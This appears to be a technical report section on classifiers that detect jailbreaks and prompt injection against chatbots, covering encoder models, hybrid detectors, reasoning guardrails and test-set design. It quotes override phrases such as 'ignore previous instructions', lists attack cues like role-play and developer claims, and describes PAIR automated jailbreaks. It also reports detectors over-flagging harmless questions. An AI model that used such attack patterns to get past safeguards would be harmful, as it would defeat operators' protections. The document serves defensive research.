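In an embedding, the instruction pattern and the sensitive term no longer have separate features, because both can affect every number. Embeddings also help the classifier handle rewording. "Disregard what you were told earlier" and "ignore previous instructions" have no words in common, but their embeddings should be close, so the classifier can apply what it learned from one to the other.

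On test prompts from the same sources as the training data, switching from TF-IDF to embeddings raised macro-F1 from 0.60 to 0.83. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts. Part of the gap may come from a badly placed threshold, because the ROC-AUC figures are much closer, at 0.90 and 0.93. Akinrele and Gowda chose each threshold using a set with only 41 harmless prompts.

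Embedding models learn to represent general meaning rather than risk. A question about recognising phishing and a request for help with phishing share a subject and many words, so their embeddings may be similar, and the small classifier on top has to find whatever difference remains. Fine-tuning, which trains the network further on labelled prompts, can enlarge that difference. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), a single BERT model that learned both to represent and to classify the prompts beat every other method tested on known jailbreaks.

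### Encoders and attention

BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa are encoders, neural networks that give each word in a text a vector (a list of numbers) and revise it over several layers to reflect the surrounding words. Developers first train them on large amounts of ordinary text. To turn one into a prompt classifier, an engineer adds a small output layer and fine-tunes the whole network on labelled prompts.

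The revisions rely on a mechanism called attention. For each word i, the encoder calculates a query vector qᵢ, a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ. It then works out how much word i should draw on each word j:

αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ ÷ √d) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ ÷ √d)

Here d is the number of entries in each query vector, and dividing by the sum over all the words makes the shares add up to 1. The output for word i is the weighted average Σⱼ αᵢⱼvⱼ. Later steps in the same layer then process this output.

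The product qᵢ·kⱼ works much like an interaction term. It depends on both words, and the encoder calculates it for every pair of words in the text, however far apart. Nobody has to list 200 million pairs in advance, because they all share one set of learned weights. What the network learns from "kill a process" can therefore carry over to "terminate a task", even if the second phrase never appears in the labelled data.

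The distance between cues is still limited, because encoders accept only a certain amount of text at once. Shire and Kim set this limit at 256 tokens for DistilBERT and 512 for DeBERTa. If an operator cuts off or splits a longer prompt, the encoder cannot combine a cue before the cut with one after it.

Shire and Kim trained DeBERTa and the TF-IDF classifier on the same 27,093 prompts. On test prompts from the same collection, DeBERTa had an F1 of 0.988 and TF-IDF 0.966. The false-positive rates differed more, at 1.2% and 5.1%. Akinrele and Gowda, who had only 694 training prompts, found a much larger gap in macro-F1, 0.93 for DeBERTa and 0.60 for TF-IDF. DeBERTa may have the greatest advantage when labelled prompts are scarce, because it has already learned a lot about language from ordinary text. But the two experiments also used different prompts and measures.

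### One harmless question in both classifiers

The table uses invented contributions to show how a TF-IDF classifier might score the question "How do I kill the browser process that keeps slowing down my laptop?"

| Feature | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|
| "kill" | +2.4 |
| "how do" | +0.3 |
| "process" | −0.7 |
| "browser" | −0.5 |
| "laptop" | −0.4 |
| Baseline and all other terms | −1.0 |
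| **Total** | **+0.1** |

A total of 0.1 gives a score of 0.52, so a threshold of 0.5 would flag the question. The shorter question "How do I kill a process?" could score lower. Common software drops one-letter words before it forms pairs, so this question contains the pair "kill process", which might contribute −2.5 because it appears mostly in technical questions. If the other contributions stay the same, the total is −1.5 and the score is 0.18. The longer question doesn't contain this pair because "the browser" separates the two words.

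The deductions are also unreliable. "Laptop" lowers the total by 0.4 in any prompt, including a threat to kill whoever stole one.

In a fine-tuned encoder, the effect of "kill" on the score depends on the words around it. Its query vector might match the keys of "process" and "browser" well, so that, for example, 40% of its new vector comes from "process" and 20% from "browser". After several layers, its vector could be similar to that of "close" or "terminate". In the threat, the new vector for "kill" would draw on the words for the victim instead. The output layer receives a summary of these revised vectors, so it can give the two prompts very different scores even though both contain "kill" and "laptop".

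An encoder can learn this distinction only if its training data teaches it. Even with attention, it can come to rely on trigger words. Islam and Surdeanu fine-tuned the same large DeBERTa model on different datasets and tested it on XSTest, which includes harmless questions with violent-sounding words. The version trained on AEGIS2.0 flagged 33.6% of the harmless prompts, and the one trained on WildGuardMix flagged 6.4%.

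### Combining an encoder with hand-written cues

An engineer with a good list of cues can give it to an encoder-based classifier as extra input. *Detection Method for Prompt Injection* (Ji, Li and Mao, 2025) does this with a detector called DMPI-PMHFE, which processes each prompt in two parallel channels.

One channel uses DeBERTa to produce a vector for each word, then averages these vectors into one for the whole prompt. The other uses a program to check the prompt for ten hand-written features and record a 1 or 0 for each.

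Eight of the features use word lists, which cover orders to ignore instructions, urgency, praise, secrecy, encoding, role-play, claims to be a developer or manager, and immoral content. Ji and colleagues built the lists from frequent keywords in the attacks in their training data and added synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. A single match anywhere in the prompt sets the feature to 1. The other two features detect structure, namely a series of question-and-answer examples and a repeated word or phrase.

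Most of these features are instruction patterns. Only the list for immoral content resembles a list of sensitive terms, and its words, such as "violent" and "illegal", are very general. The detector therefore depends mainly on DeBERTa to recognise subjects such as malware.

The lists would make poor rules on their own because they include common words. "Great" counts as praise, "manager" as a claim of authority and "play" as role-play. Rao and colleagues tried using a similar set of keywords and structural patterns as a complete detector, blocking any prompt that contained enough of them. They rejected it because it flagged harmless prompts that contained common keywords and missed reworded attacks.

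DMPI-PMHFE instead appends the ten values to the DeBERTa vector and passes the result through a layer of units that each calculate max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of the inputs. Such a unit can act as an interaction term. For two yes/no cues c₁ and c₂, max(0, c₁ + c₂ − 1) is 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The network can therefore learn to give weight to "play" only when the DeBERTa values also suggest an attack. A final layer converts the results into probabilities.

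Ji and colleagues started with a public collection of 7,000 harmless and 3,000 malicious prompts and added 3,000 more generated by GPT-4o. The additions cover 15 attack patterns and include harmless prompts with the same patterns, so that the classifier would not learn to treat a pattern as proof of an attack. They held out a tenth of this collection, safeguard-v2, for testing and also used two outside test sets.

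The researchers tested DeBERTa alone, then with the word lists, and then with the structural features as well, to measure what each group of features added. The table gives precision and recall for these three versions in that order.

| Test set | DeBERTa alone | With word lists | With all ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeguard-v2 | 99.6% / 93.3% | 98.8% / 95.6% | 98.0% / 98.6% |
| ivanleomk-v2 (610 prompts) | 97.7% / 91.8% | 98.7% / 92.2% | 98.2% / 93.9% |
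| deepset-v2 (354 prompts) | 91.6% / 77.9% | 95.3% / 79.2% | 97.0% / 84.3% |

On the outside sets, the detector had higher precision and recall with all ten features than with DeBERTa alone. The gains are small in absolute terms. On ivanleomk-v2, the percentages correspond to 34 of 412 attacks missed by DeBERTa alone and 25 by the full detector. Ji and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so some of this difference could be chance.

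The published figures for the full detector on safeguard-v2 are inconsistent. The results for the other versions imply that the test set contains about 505 attacks, so a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 98.6% would mean about 17 errors, but the published accuracy of 97.94% would mean about 27. If the accuracy is correct, the structural features made almost no difference on this set, since accuracy without them was already 97.86%.

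Ji and colleagues also placed the detector in front of five language models and ran 251 attacks. Successful attacks fell from 180 to 36 on GLM-4-9B and from 73 to 26 on GPT-4o. The test included no harmless prompts, so it doesn't measure how many of those the detector would have blocked.

Akinrele and Gowda combine the two kinds of evidence later. They leave a fine-tuned RoBERTa unchanged and feed its output probability and the Instruction Boundary Violation Score into a logistic regression. On test prompts from the same sources as the training data, macro-F1 stayed at 0.954, though the effect varies between test sets. This design makes it easy to measure what the rules add. But RoBERTa has already reduced the prompt to one number, so the regression cannot learn that a cue matters more for one subject than for another.

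### Seeing which words led to a decision

A reviewer can list each word's contribution to a TF-IDF classifier's score, as in the browser example, but an encoder provides no such list. Its attention shares show which vectors it mixed, but each layer has several sets of shares, and a large share does not prove that a word affected the result. General tools such as LIME and SHAP remove or mask words and measure how the score changes, which requires many runs for a single prompt.

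Islam and Surdeanu's Lightweight Explainable Guardrail produces an explanation along with its decision. A shared DeBERTa encoder feeds two small output layers, one that classifies the prompt and one that marks each word as safe or unsafe. Training on both tasks changes the shared word vectors, so the word labels can also influence how the guardrail classifies prompts. Some larger guardrails write out their reasoning, but Islam and Surdeanu object that this reasoning is not guaranteed to match the basis of the decision.

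Existing collections labeled only whole prompts, so Islam and Surdeanu used GPT-4o-mini to label the words. They asked it separately why a prompt was safe and why the same prompt was unsafe, each time asking which words were responsible. They used the answers only if the model rejected the false premise and accepted the true one, and kept only the words that appeared in both lists. For a request to hack into an account and steal personal data, the shared words were "hack" and "steal personal data". The method produced word labels for between 66% and 86% of the prompts in each collection. They trained the guardrail on the remaining prompts without word labels.

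During training, some mistakes about words count for more than others. The multiplier is:

1 + δ(1 − p)^γ

Here p is the probability the guardrail assigned to the correct label, and γ is a setting that reduces the extra penalty when p is high. If a word has its usual label, δ is the difference between its numbers of safe and unsafe uses in the training data, divided by their total. If it has the opposite label, δ is 0.

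For example, if "kill" is unsafe in 90 of 100 uses, δ is 0.8. With γ at 2, if the guardrail gives the correct label, "unsafe", a probability of 20%, the penalty multiplies its error by 1.51. In a question about a computer process, "kill" is safe, so δ is 0 and an error has its normal weight. The extra penalty therefore strengthens the usual association, and the guardrail has to learn the exceptions from ordinary training. This penalty and a similar one for whole prompts together improved 22 of 36 results, including 17 of 24 on collections that the guardrail had not trained on.

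With the large encoder, adding word labels made little difference to F1 on AEGIS2.0 (87.4% to 87.5%) and WildGuardMix (87.1% to 87.7%), but raised it from 74.5% to 78.6% on ToxicChat. With the smaller base encoder, word labels lowered F1 on all three collections. They also reduced the share of harmless XSTest questions that the large encoder flagged, from 33.6% to 22.0% after training on AEGIS2.0 and from 6.4% to 1.6% after training on WildGuardMix.

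Islam and Surdeanu tested whether the marked words had affected the guardrail's decisions by masking them and running it again. When they masked the three words most confidently marked as unsafe, F1 for the large version fell from 87.8% to 37.8% on AEGIS2.0, but only from 88.0% to 77.7% on WildGuardMix, where much of the evidence must lie in other words. The fall on AEGIS2.0 suggests that the marked words mattered, but a comparison with randomly chosen words would have made the test stronger. Masking the dangerous words can also make a prompt harmless, in which case the guardrail is right to change its answer.

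The guardrail's explanations matched GPT-4o-mini's labels much better than explanations from LIME or SHAP did. On AEGIS2.0, the guardrail's F1 was 79.6%, compared with 31.7% for LIME and 45.9% for SHAP. The guardrail had an advantage because it had trained on labels made the same way. When a human expert labelled 50 of the prompts, the guardrail's F1 against those labels was 66.1%.

The expert and GPT-4o-mini disagreed mostly about where a phrase ends. GPT-4o-mini often marked only "kill", while the expert marked "kill someone". A reviewer who sees only "kill" highlighted cannot tell whether the guardrail also used the word "someone".

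## How can a classifier judge a request that has both a harmless and a harmful reading?

The words around "kill" can show whether a prompt is about a computer process or a person, but not who is asking. Phishing means sending fake messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money. "Explain how phishing works" has only one meaning, but it could come from a student writing an essay, a manager training staff to spot fake emails or a novice fraudster.

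*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users react to chatbot safeguards, gives each of its ambiguous questions two motives. For example, a camper and someone who may need to burn evidence both ask how to light a fire without matches.

A classifier that receives only the text has to give identical requests the same score, whether the sender's purpose is harmless or harmful. Suppose 1,000 people send the same question about how phishing works, and 10 of them are fraudsters. Blocking the question stops the 10 but also turns away the other 990, while allowing it gives all 1,000 an answer. A better model still cannot tell the two groups apart. At best, it can correctly estimate that 1% of the senders are fraudsters and leave the operator to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

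Even when the sender's purpose is unknown, the classifier can distinguish between requests on the same subject by the amount of help requested. An explanation of phishing is much less useful to a fraudster than a finished phishing email.

### Rating the subject and the request separately

Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, have a language model rate each prompt before answering it. It gives four whole-number scores from 0 to 10:

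- Severity is how dangerous the activity is, regardless of how the user asks about it.
- Actionability is how far the prompt asks for details that someone could act on, such as steps, tools or quantities.
- Evasion is how strongly the prompt tries to get around safety rules.
- Targeting is how far it specifies real people, places or times.

Severity and actionability correspond roughly to the sensitive term and the how-to pattern, but the model rates what the prompt means instead of matching words on a list. The method then combines the scores:

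r = max(S, ½S + ½ × (P₁ + P₂) ÷ 2)

S is severity, and P₁ and P₂ are the two highest of the other three scores. Shen and colleagues drop the third because they expect strong evidence to appear on only a few scales and the rest to add noise. A prompt counts as high-risk if r is above 5. The table applies the formula to invented ratings.

| Request | Severity | Actionability | Evasion | Targeting | r | High-risk? |
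|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I recognise a phishing email?" | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | No |
| "Explain how phishing works" | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | No |
| "Explain step by step how phishing works" | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | No |
| The same, "for a school essay" | 5 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 5.25 | Yes |
| A request for a phishing email to a named company's accounts team | 5 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 6.25 | Yes |

In the third row, asking for steps does not change the score. If evasion and targeting are both 0, the second part of the formula is at most ½S + 2.5, which exceeds 5 only when severity is already above 5. A request for detail therefore cannot make a prompt high-risk by itself, but high severity can. If the model rated phishing 6 instead of 5, the last four requests would all be high-risk, including the plain question.

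The method rates the subject and the request separately but loses much of the distinction when it combines them. Shen and colleagues argue that severity sets an upper bound on the potential harm, but their formula makes it a lower bound on the score. Multiplying severity by actionability and dividing by 10 would make severity an upper bound. A history question about nerve gas, with a severity of 9 and an actionability of 1, would then score 0.9 instead of 9. They chose the lower bound because they think a very dangerous subject should never get a low score, even without a request for instructions. This cautious choice gives high scores to harmless questions about dangerous subjects.

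An inflated score does less harm here than it would in a gateway, because the score doesn't block anything. It sets how much a small safety-trained model influences the answer. As the main model writes, the method compares the two models' probabilities for the next word. When enough disagreement has built up, it moves the main model's probabilities towards the safety model's, by 90% of the difference for a high-risk prompt and 10% for any other. A harmless question with an inflated score can still get a normal answer if the two models mostly agree.

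Shen and colleagues tested the whole method on several models. One test used PAIR, an automated attack in which one language model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works. The method reduced PAIR's success rate against the Vicuna model from 76% to 6%. It also lowered Vicuna's score on harmless prompts that look malicious from 79.2% to 65.0% (higher is better). With the ratings removed and the safety model's influence fixed at 75%, PAIR succeeded between 2% and 8% of the time, so the ratings seem to contribute little to stopping this attack. They are meant to avoid applying the stronger setting to harmless prompts.

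### Arguing both readings before deciding

A classifier can also write out the case for each reading and then choose between them. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu do this with Arbiter, a classifier built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model (*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, 2026). They object that earlier reasoning classifiers often learned from explanations that a larger model wrote after seeing the correct label, which teaches a classifier to justify one answer rather than weigh two.

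Arbiter first writes the strongest case that the prompt is harmless and the strongest case that it is harmful, each in up to 24 tokens. It then compares them in up to 40 tokens, states which is stronger and returns a label. If the label is "unsafe", it also quotes the words responsible. For the phishing question, the harmless case might be that people need to understand a common fraud to avoid it, and the harmful case that the answer could help someone commit it. Arbiter could then note in its comparison that the prompt contains no request for a message, target or tool.

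To create the training data, the original Llama model writes both cases and a comparison for every training prompt, without seeing the label. It writes the two cases separately, and a program shuffles their order so that the model doesn't learn to favour whichever comes first. Islam and colleagues then fine-tune the same model to produce this text followed by the correct label. Because the original model's comparison sometimes favours the wrong case, an extra term in the training objective pushes the model's internal representation of the comparison towards the case that matches the label.

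Islam and colleagues also had to change how training counts errors. Standard fine-tuning averages the error over every token, so with 88 tokens of reasoning and one for the label, the label would count for only about 1% of the average. They instead average the error for each part of the output separately, then give the label ten times the weight of all the reasoning.

The new weighting may matter more than the two-sided argument. The version that argued both sides had a lower F1 than a version without reasoning in eight of nine comparisons under standard training, but a higher F1 in eight of nine with the new weighting. The published comparison has no version that uses the new weighting without reasoning, so it cannot separate the two effects. There is stronger evidence that arguing both sides works better than reasoning freely. With the new weighting in both versions, Arbiter outperformed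 a model that reasoned freely in all six tests on collections it had not trained on, by between 0.1 and 4.2 points. On the collections it had trained on, it did better in only one of three tests.

Arbiter also did well on XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words. After training on WildGuardMix, it flagged 4.80% of the harmless prompts and missed 3.00% of the harmful ones. But Islam and Surdeanu's guardrail, trained on the same collection, flagged only 1.6% of the harmless prompts, so a classifier doesn't need written arguments to avoid such false alarms. XSTest may also be a poor test of whether written arguments help, because the wording of many of its prompts makes their meaning clear, as in "kill a process".

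The arguments are also an unreliable guide to the decision. Two people read Arbiter's reasoning for 200 AEGIS2.0 prompts and found that the comparison disagreed with the final label about 15% of the time. The comparison was correct about 80% of the time. Based on Arbiter's error rates on the full test set, the label is correct about 86% of the time on an even mix of safe and unsafe prompts. The label must therefore depend partly on something the comparison leaves out.

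### Replacing the written arguments with learned slots

Writing the arguments is slow because the model must run again for every token. A follow-up paper, *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026), replaces the written arguments with 32 learned slots that follow the prompt. Its classifier, LR-Guard, uses eight slots for the harmless case, eight for the harmful case and 16 for the comparison, and processes them all in a single run.

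LR-Guard learns from Arbiter what to put in the slots. Training pushes the internal representation of each group of slots towards Arbiter's representation of the matching text. LR-Guard also learns from Arbiter's label probabilities and the correct labels. When Arbiter got a training prompt wrong, training ignores Arbiter's comparison and label and gives less weight to Arbiter's two cases.

The table compares the versions trained on WildGuardMix.

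| Measure | Arbiter | LR-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on WildGuardMix | 89.1% | 88.9% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts flagged | 4.80% | 4.00% |
| Harmful XSTest prompts missed | 3.00% | 4.50% |
| Harmless AEGIS2.0 prompts flagged | 38.45% | 40.11% |
| Time for a single prompt | 9.82 s | 0.51 s |
| Time per prompt in batches of 50 | 0.66 s | 0.06 s |

LR-Guard is nearly as accurate as Arbiter and takes a small fraction of the time. It has a lower false-positive rate on XSTest but misses more attacks, so it may just be slightly more lenient there. When it processes prompts in batches, it takes about as long as the classifier without reasoning in the Arbiter experiments, which needed 0.067 seconds per prompt. Arbiter takes almost ten seconds per prompt, which would be too slow for most live chatbots, at least on the hardware Islam and colleagues used.

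They also tested whether the slots affect the decision by replacing the contents of one prompt's slots with those from another. When the other prompt had the opposite label, LR-Guard generally became less confident in the correct answer. The slots therefore hold information that LR-Guard uses, but this doesn't prove that they hold two competing arguments.

A reviewer who wants an explanation can have a separate component turn the slots back into text. One annotator checked 100 of these reconstructions, and in 72 of them all three parts kept the meaning of what Arbiter had written. The component produces the text after the decision, so the text does not affect the label.

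### Giving a general model fixed steps

An operator can also give a general language model a detailed procedure instead of training it. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a classifier of this kind that GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, uses to protect public service chatbots. The classifier receives the latest message and the conversation before it.

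The model first sets aside any fictional, academic or historical framing to find the core request. It then assigns the request to one of five categories:

- a workflow instruction, such as an order to reformat a table
- a factual overview
- safety knowledge, such as how to protect against a threat
- detailed methods for causing harm
- an attempt to bypass safety rules.

The classifier also records how much detail the user requests, whether the prompt contains defensive wording and how much harm could result. It then has to review its draft verdict. If the draft flags the prompt, the classifier checks whether the user might only be giving a blunt instruction. If the draft allows the prompt, it checks whether the user is requesting harmful methods without a defensive purpose. It then returns a final verdict with high, medium or low confidence, and a program converts this result to a score between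 0 and 1 so that operators can adjust the strictness.

Under these rules, "explain how phishing works" is an attack, while "explain how to identify phishing emails" is legitimate. The model must flag a prompt if its subject is harmful, the level of detail is unclear and there is no defensive wording, so it always treats an ambiguous request as harmful. If someone who had just received a suspicious text message asked a government chatbot how phishing works, the model would flag the question.

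Le and colleagues tested the procedure on 929 prompts. The 770 harmless ones came from real chatbot traffic, and the team deliberately included some that sound like attacks. In one, a user tells the chatbot to ignore earlier prompts and then asks about claiming a taxi fare. The other 159 were attacks that GPT-4o generated with the PAIR method. The counts below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

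| Classifier | Attacks flagged (of 159) | Harmless prompts flagged (of 770) | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite with the procedure | 138 | 30 | 1.52 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview with the procedure | 146 | 37 | 2.02 s |
| GPT-5.1 with the procedure | 125 | 3 | 4.04 s |
| PromptGuard, a small encoder | 25 | 37 | 0.04 s |

GovTech chose Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite for live use because of its speed. Given the same written rules, GPT-5.1 missed 13 more attacks but raised only a tenth as many false alarms. The rules therefore leave a lot to the model's judgement, and switching models is likely to change which requests are classified as harmful.

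The fixed steps seem to help. For every model they tested, Le and colleagues got a higher F1 with them than with an OpenAI procedure in which the model directly gives a verdict and a confidence score. Also turning on the models' built-in reasoning lowered F1 in every case. With only 159 attacks, small differences between models could be due to chance. Le and colleagues also warn that the same model can give different verdicts on the same prompt.

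### Can a sender fake a harmless purpose?

A stated purpose is easy to fake, so Akinrele and Gowda's suppressors ignore educational wording when stronger cues are present. Shen and colleagues go further and tell their model to ignore claimed intent and to count educational framing as a sign of evasion. This stops attackers from benefiting from a false claim, but it can penalise honest users for explaining themselves. The student in the fourth row of the ratings table would have avoided the high-risk group by not mentioning the essay.

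The GovTech procedure is less consistent. It tells the model not to rely on a claim such as "for prevention", but its list of acceptable defensive words includes "prevent". Its decision tree also allows a request for detailed harmful methods if the request includes defensive wording. In practice, the model would be judging the sender's purpose by the choice of verb, which is as easy to fake as a stated purpose. Rating the requested detail separately, even when the wording is defensive, would close this gap.

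The detail a request asks for is harder to disguise because the sender needs it in the answer. A fraudster who asks how to recognise phishing will mostly get a list of warning signs. To get a message that is ready to send, the fraudster has to ask for one in some form, whatever reason they give. This is a good argument for giving actionability more weight than Shen and colleagues do.

A classifier that rates only the requested detail will treat defenders and attackers alike when they ask for the same thing. For example, many companies test their staff with simulated phishing emails, and a realistic one is just as useful to a criminal. To tell the two senders apart, the operator needs evidence from outside the prompt, such as a verified account or proof that the company has authorised the test.

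Another option is to answer in part. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) recommends full help for harmless requests, limited help when the intent is ambiguous, and refusal or redirection when the answer would directly support harm. For example, a chatbot could describe common phishing tricks without writing a phishing email. A gateway that only forwards or blocks prompts can't give a partial answer, but it could forward the prompt with an instruction to leave out operational detail. The model may not apply that limit reliably. *OpenSafeIntent* tests matched harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same tasks, and finds that small changes in wording often change how models respond to the ambiguous ones.

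*SRD-GUARD* (2026) uses four language models to look for hidden intent by rewriting the prompt and comparing the risk scores of the original and the new versions. According to the paper's discussion, the method cannot stop every attack without also blocking some borderline harmless requests.

### When people disagree about the label

We knew the purposes of the fraudster and the student, but people who label test prompts have only the text and often have to guess the purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) sorts prompts into benign, malicious and dual-use, the last being prompts that seem legitimate but could be harmful depending on the operational detail. It calls intent "relatively subjective" and gives the example of a request to exploit a buffer overflow, a common type of software flaw. Its automated labeller sometimes marks such prompts as malicious when they are arguably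 dual-use.

Experts also find such requests hard to judge. For *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), three cybersecurity specialists reviewed 300 candidate requests and discussed the ones they disagreed about. They kept only the 150 requests that all three agreed fitted their category and met other standards, such as being natural and self-contained. Requests could be discarded for failing those other standards, so the number discarded doesn't measure how often the experts disagreed about harm. Of the 150 they kept, 50 are in a category for ambiguous cases, where either limited help or refusal would be reasonable.

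Most test sets have no category for requests that have both a harmless and a harmful reading. In *GLiGuard*, Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026) compare several safety classifiers, including Qwen3Guard, which can label a prompt "controversial" when the operator's policy determines whether it is harmful. The benchmarks accept only two labels, so the researchers convert any other verdict to one of those before scoring. A classifier therefore gets no credit for correctly recognising that a case is open to dispute.

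Some labels look doubtful. One attack that Le and colleagues print asks how a community can organise to make its voice heard about government policies it opposes. An automated attacker wrote it, which presumably explains why it is labelled harmful, but a citizen could send the same words. If a classifier allowed this prompt, its measured recall would fall, even though many people would consider that the right decision.

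Disputed labels limit how precisely anyone can rank classifiers. Suppose annotators would split evenly over 10% of the prompts in a test set and agree about the rest. A classifier that got every undisputed prompt right would still match only about half of the disputed labels, so its accuracy would be about 95%. Another classifier that scored 96% might have gained the extra point only by learning the habits of the people who labelled that set.

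This could explain part of Arbiter's worst result. The version trained on WildGuardMix flagged 38.45% of the prompts labelled harmless in AEGIS2.0, while the version trained on AEGIS2.0 flagged 13.48%. Both versions used the same method, so the difference comes from the training data. The two collections may cover different subjects, or their labellers may have used different standards for what counts as harmful. An operator can check which standard is closer to its own policy by having staff label a sample of its users' prompts and running both versions on that sample.

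## How well do these detectors find labelled attacks?

Detectors usually do well on new prompts from the same sources as their training data, and much worse on prompts from other sources. Akinrele and Gowda trained a RoBERTa detector that correctly classified 96% of prompts from familiar sources. On three test sets from unfamiliar sources, it correctly classified 67% to 75%, where guessing would get 50%.

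### How researchers build a test set, and what spoils it

Researchers usually combine attacks from some public collections with harmless prompts from others, relabel each prompt as attack or harmless, remove duplicates, and split the data into three sets. They fit the classifier on the training set, choose settings such as the threshold on the validation set, and measure performance once on the test set.

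The test overstates a classifier's performance if the training data contains near-copies of test prompts, because the classifier can then rely on memorised examples. Rao and colleagues made sure that no prompt appeared in more than one part of their collection, and concluded that their results show how the classifier handles unseen attacks. But this check treats two prompts that differ by one word as different. Some of their attacks also came from an automated generator, which can produce many variants of the same request. Akinrele and Gowda standardised characters and spacing before comparing prompts, which finds disguised copies but not rewordings. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) went further in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* by removing prompts that overlapped in meaning.

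Differences in style are harder to remove. If all the attacks come from one website and all the harmless prompts from another, a classifier can score well by recognising the website. Rao and colleagues took their harmless prompts from public collections of ordinary instructions and removed by hand any that might resemble an attack, which made the two groups even easier to tell apart. In their test, their SVM blocked 96.5% of attacks, while ShieldGemma, a ready-made safety classifier from Google, blocked 4.6%. The SVM had the advantage of training on prompts from the same sources, though ShieldGemma may well be weak against these attacks too.

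Tuning on the test set also inflates results, even if the researcher only uses the set to pick the best of several detectors. Suppose 20 detectors each catch 50% of attacks in the long run and make independent errors. On a test with 100 attacks, the best of the 20 would catch about 59 on average, by luck. Real variants of a detector make similar errors, so the effect is usually smaller.

### One set of detectors on three unfamiliar test sets

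Akinrele and Gowda designed their experiment to avoid most of these problems. They trained each detector on 694 prompts (504 attacks and 190 harmless) from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and deepset's injection collection. They chose thresholds using 149 validation prompts and fixed them before testing. They repeated this with three random splits of the same data and averaged the results.

| Test set | Attacks | Harmless prompts | False alarms allowed at a 1% rate |
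|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 109 from the training sources | 40 from the training sources | 0 |
| Broad | 384 harmful requests from HarmBench | 384 ordinary instructions from Alpaca | 3 |
| Hard-benign | 339 injections from a public collection | 339 from NotInject, full of words typical of attacks | 3 |
| Standard injection | 1,993 from Qualifire | 1,993 from Qualifire | 19 |

Only the Qualifire set takes both its attacks and its benign prompts from one published collection. In the broad and hard-benign sets, the two classes come from different sources, so a detector could score higher by picking up on differences in style between the sources.

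The results below use two measures. The first is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for harmless prompts, calculated here with a threshold fixed in advance. On a balanced test set, random guessing gets about 0.5, and a detector that flags everything gets 0.33 because its F1 for harmless prompts is zero. The second is recall at a 1% false-positive rate. For this measure, Akinrele and Gowda set the threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of the harmless prompts in the test set. This uses the test labels, so an operator who had to set the threshold beforehand might get lower recall.

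| Detector | Broad | Hard-benign | Standard injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.50 / 11.1% | **0.81** / 23.2% | 0.67 / 3.8% |
| Word counts + flags | 0.56 / 11.0% | 0.62 / 1.1% | 0.59 / 1.3% |
| Word counts + flags + rule components | 0.59 / 8.9% | 0.65 / 1.2% | 0.61 / 2.2% |
| Embeddings | 0.72 / 18.7% | 0.61 / 1.4% | 0.72 / 6.3% |
| Embeddings + rule score | 0.73 / 18.7% | 0.65 / 1.4% | **0.73** / 6.3% |
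| RoBERTa | 0.75 / 43.6% | 0.64 / 11.1% | 0.64 / 10.0% |
| DeBERTa | **0.75** / 33.7% | 0.73 / **35.2%** | 0.64 / 9.8% |
| RoBERTa + rule score | 0.75 / **45.6%** | 0.61 / 10.1% | 0.64 / 9.9% |
| RoBERTa + rule components | 0.75 / **45.6%** | 0.61 / 27.9% | 0.64 / **11.8%** |

*Each cell gives macro-F1, then recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Bold marks the best result in each column on each measure, before rounding.*

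A different detector has the highest macro-F1 on each test set, and no detector leads on both measures on any set. DeBERTa's lead of less than 0.01 on the broad set is too small to matter, because its macro-F1 varied by about 0.04 between the three divisions.

Plain word counts succeed on the hard-benign set more because of the set than because of the method. On the broad set, the same detector's macro-F1 is no better than guessing. Akinrele and Gowda attribute the success to wording specific to the attacks in the hard-benign set. Those attacks all come from one collection, so a few recurring phrases could separate many of them from NotInject's questions.

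Low recall at a 1% false positive rate is the more serious problem for an operator. At that rate, the best of these detectors misses 88% of attacks in the Qualifire set. Qualifire is also the largest test set, so a few unusual harmless prompts affect its figures the least.

The familiar set is too small to measure a 1% false-positive rate. It has 40 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm is a rate of 2.5%, and the threshold has to be high enough to flag none of them. Even a detector that flags none could have an actual false-positive rate as high as 7%, at the 95% confidence level. DeBERTa's recall of 74% at that threshold is the share of attacks that score higher than the highest-scoring harmless prompt, and a different prompt could change it a lot. Word counts had an average recall of 28%, with a standard deviation of 23 points across the three divisions.

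### What hand-written cues add

The flags in the table are yes/no features for override phrases, mentions of the system prompt, orders to disregard rules and changes of role. Adding these flags to word counts raised macro-F1 from 0.50 to 0.56 on the broad set, but cut it from 0.81 to 0.62 on the hard-benign set. At a 1% false-positive rate on the hard-benign set, the number of attacks found fell from about 79 to 4 out of 339.

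NotInject's harmless prompts contain many of the same trigger words, so the flags raise the scores of prompts that the detector should pass. The flags also worsen results on the Qualifire set, whose harmless prompts were not selected for their trigger words. Hand-written flags are therefore risky when the training data has few harmless prompts that set them off, because the classifier learns to treat a flag as near-proof of an attack.

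Adding the components of the Instruction Boundary Violation Score, the hand-written rule score described earlier, recovered a little of this loss. But word counts with flags and rules still did worse than word counts alone on the hard-benign and Qualifire sets.

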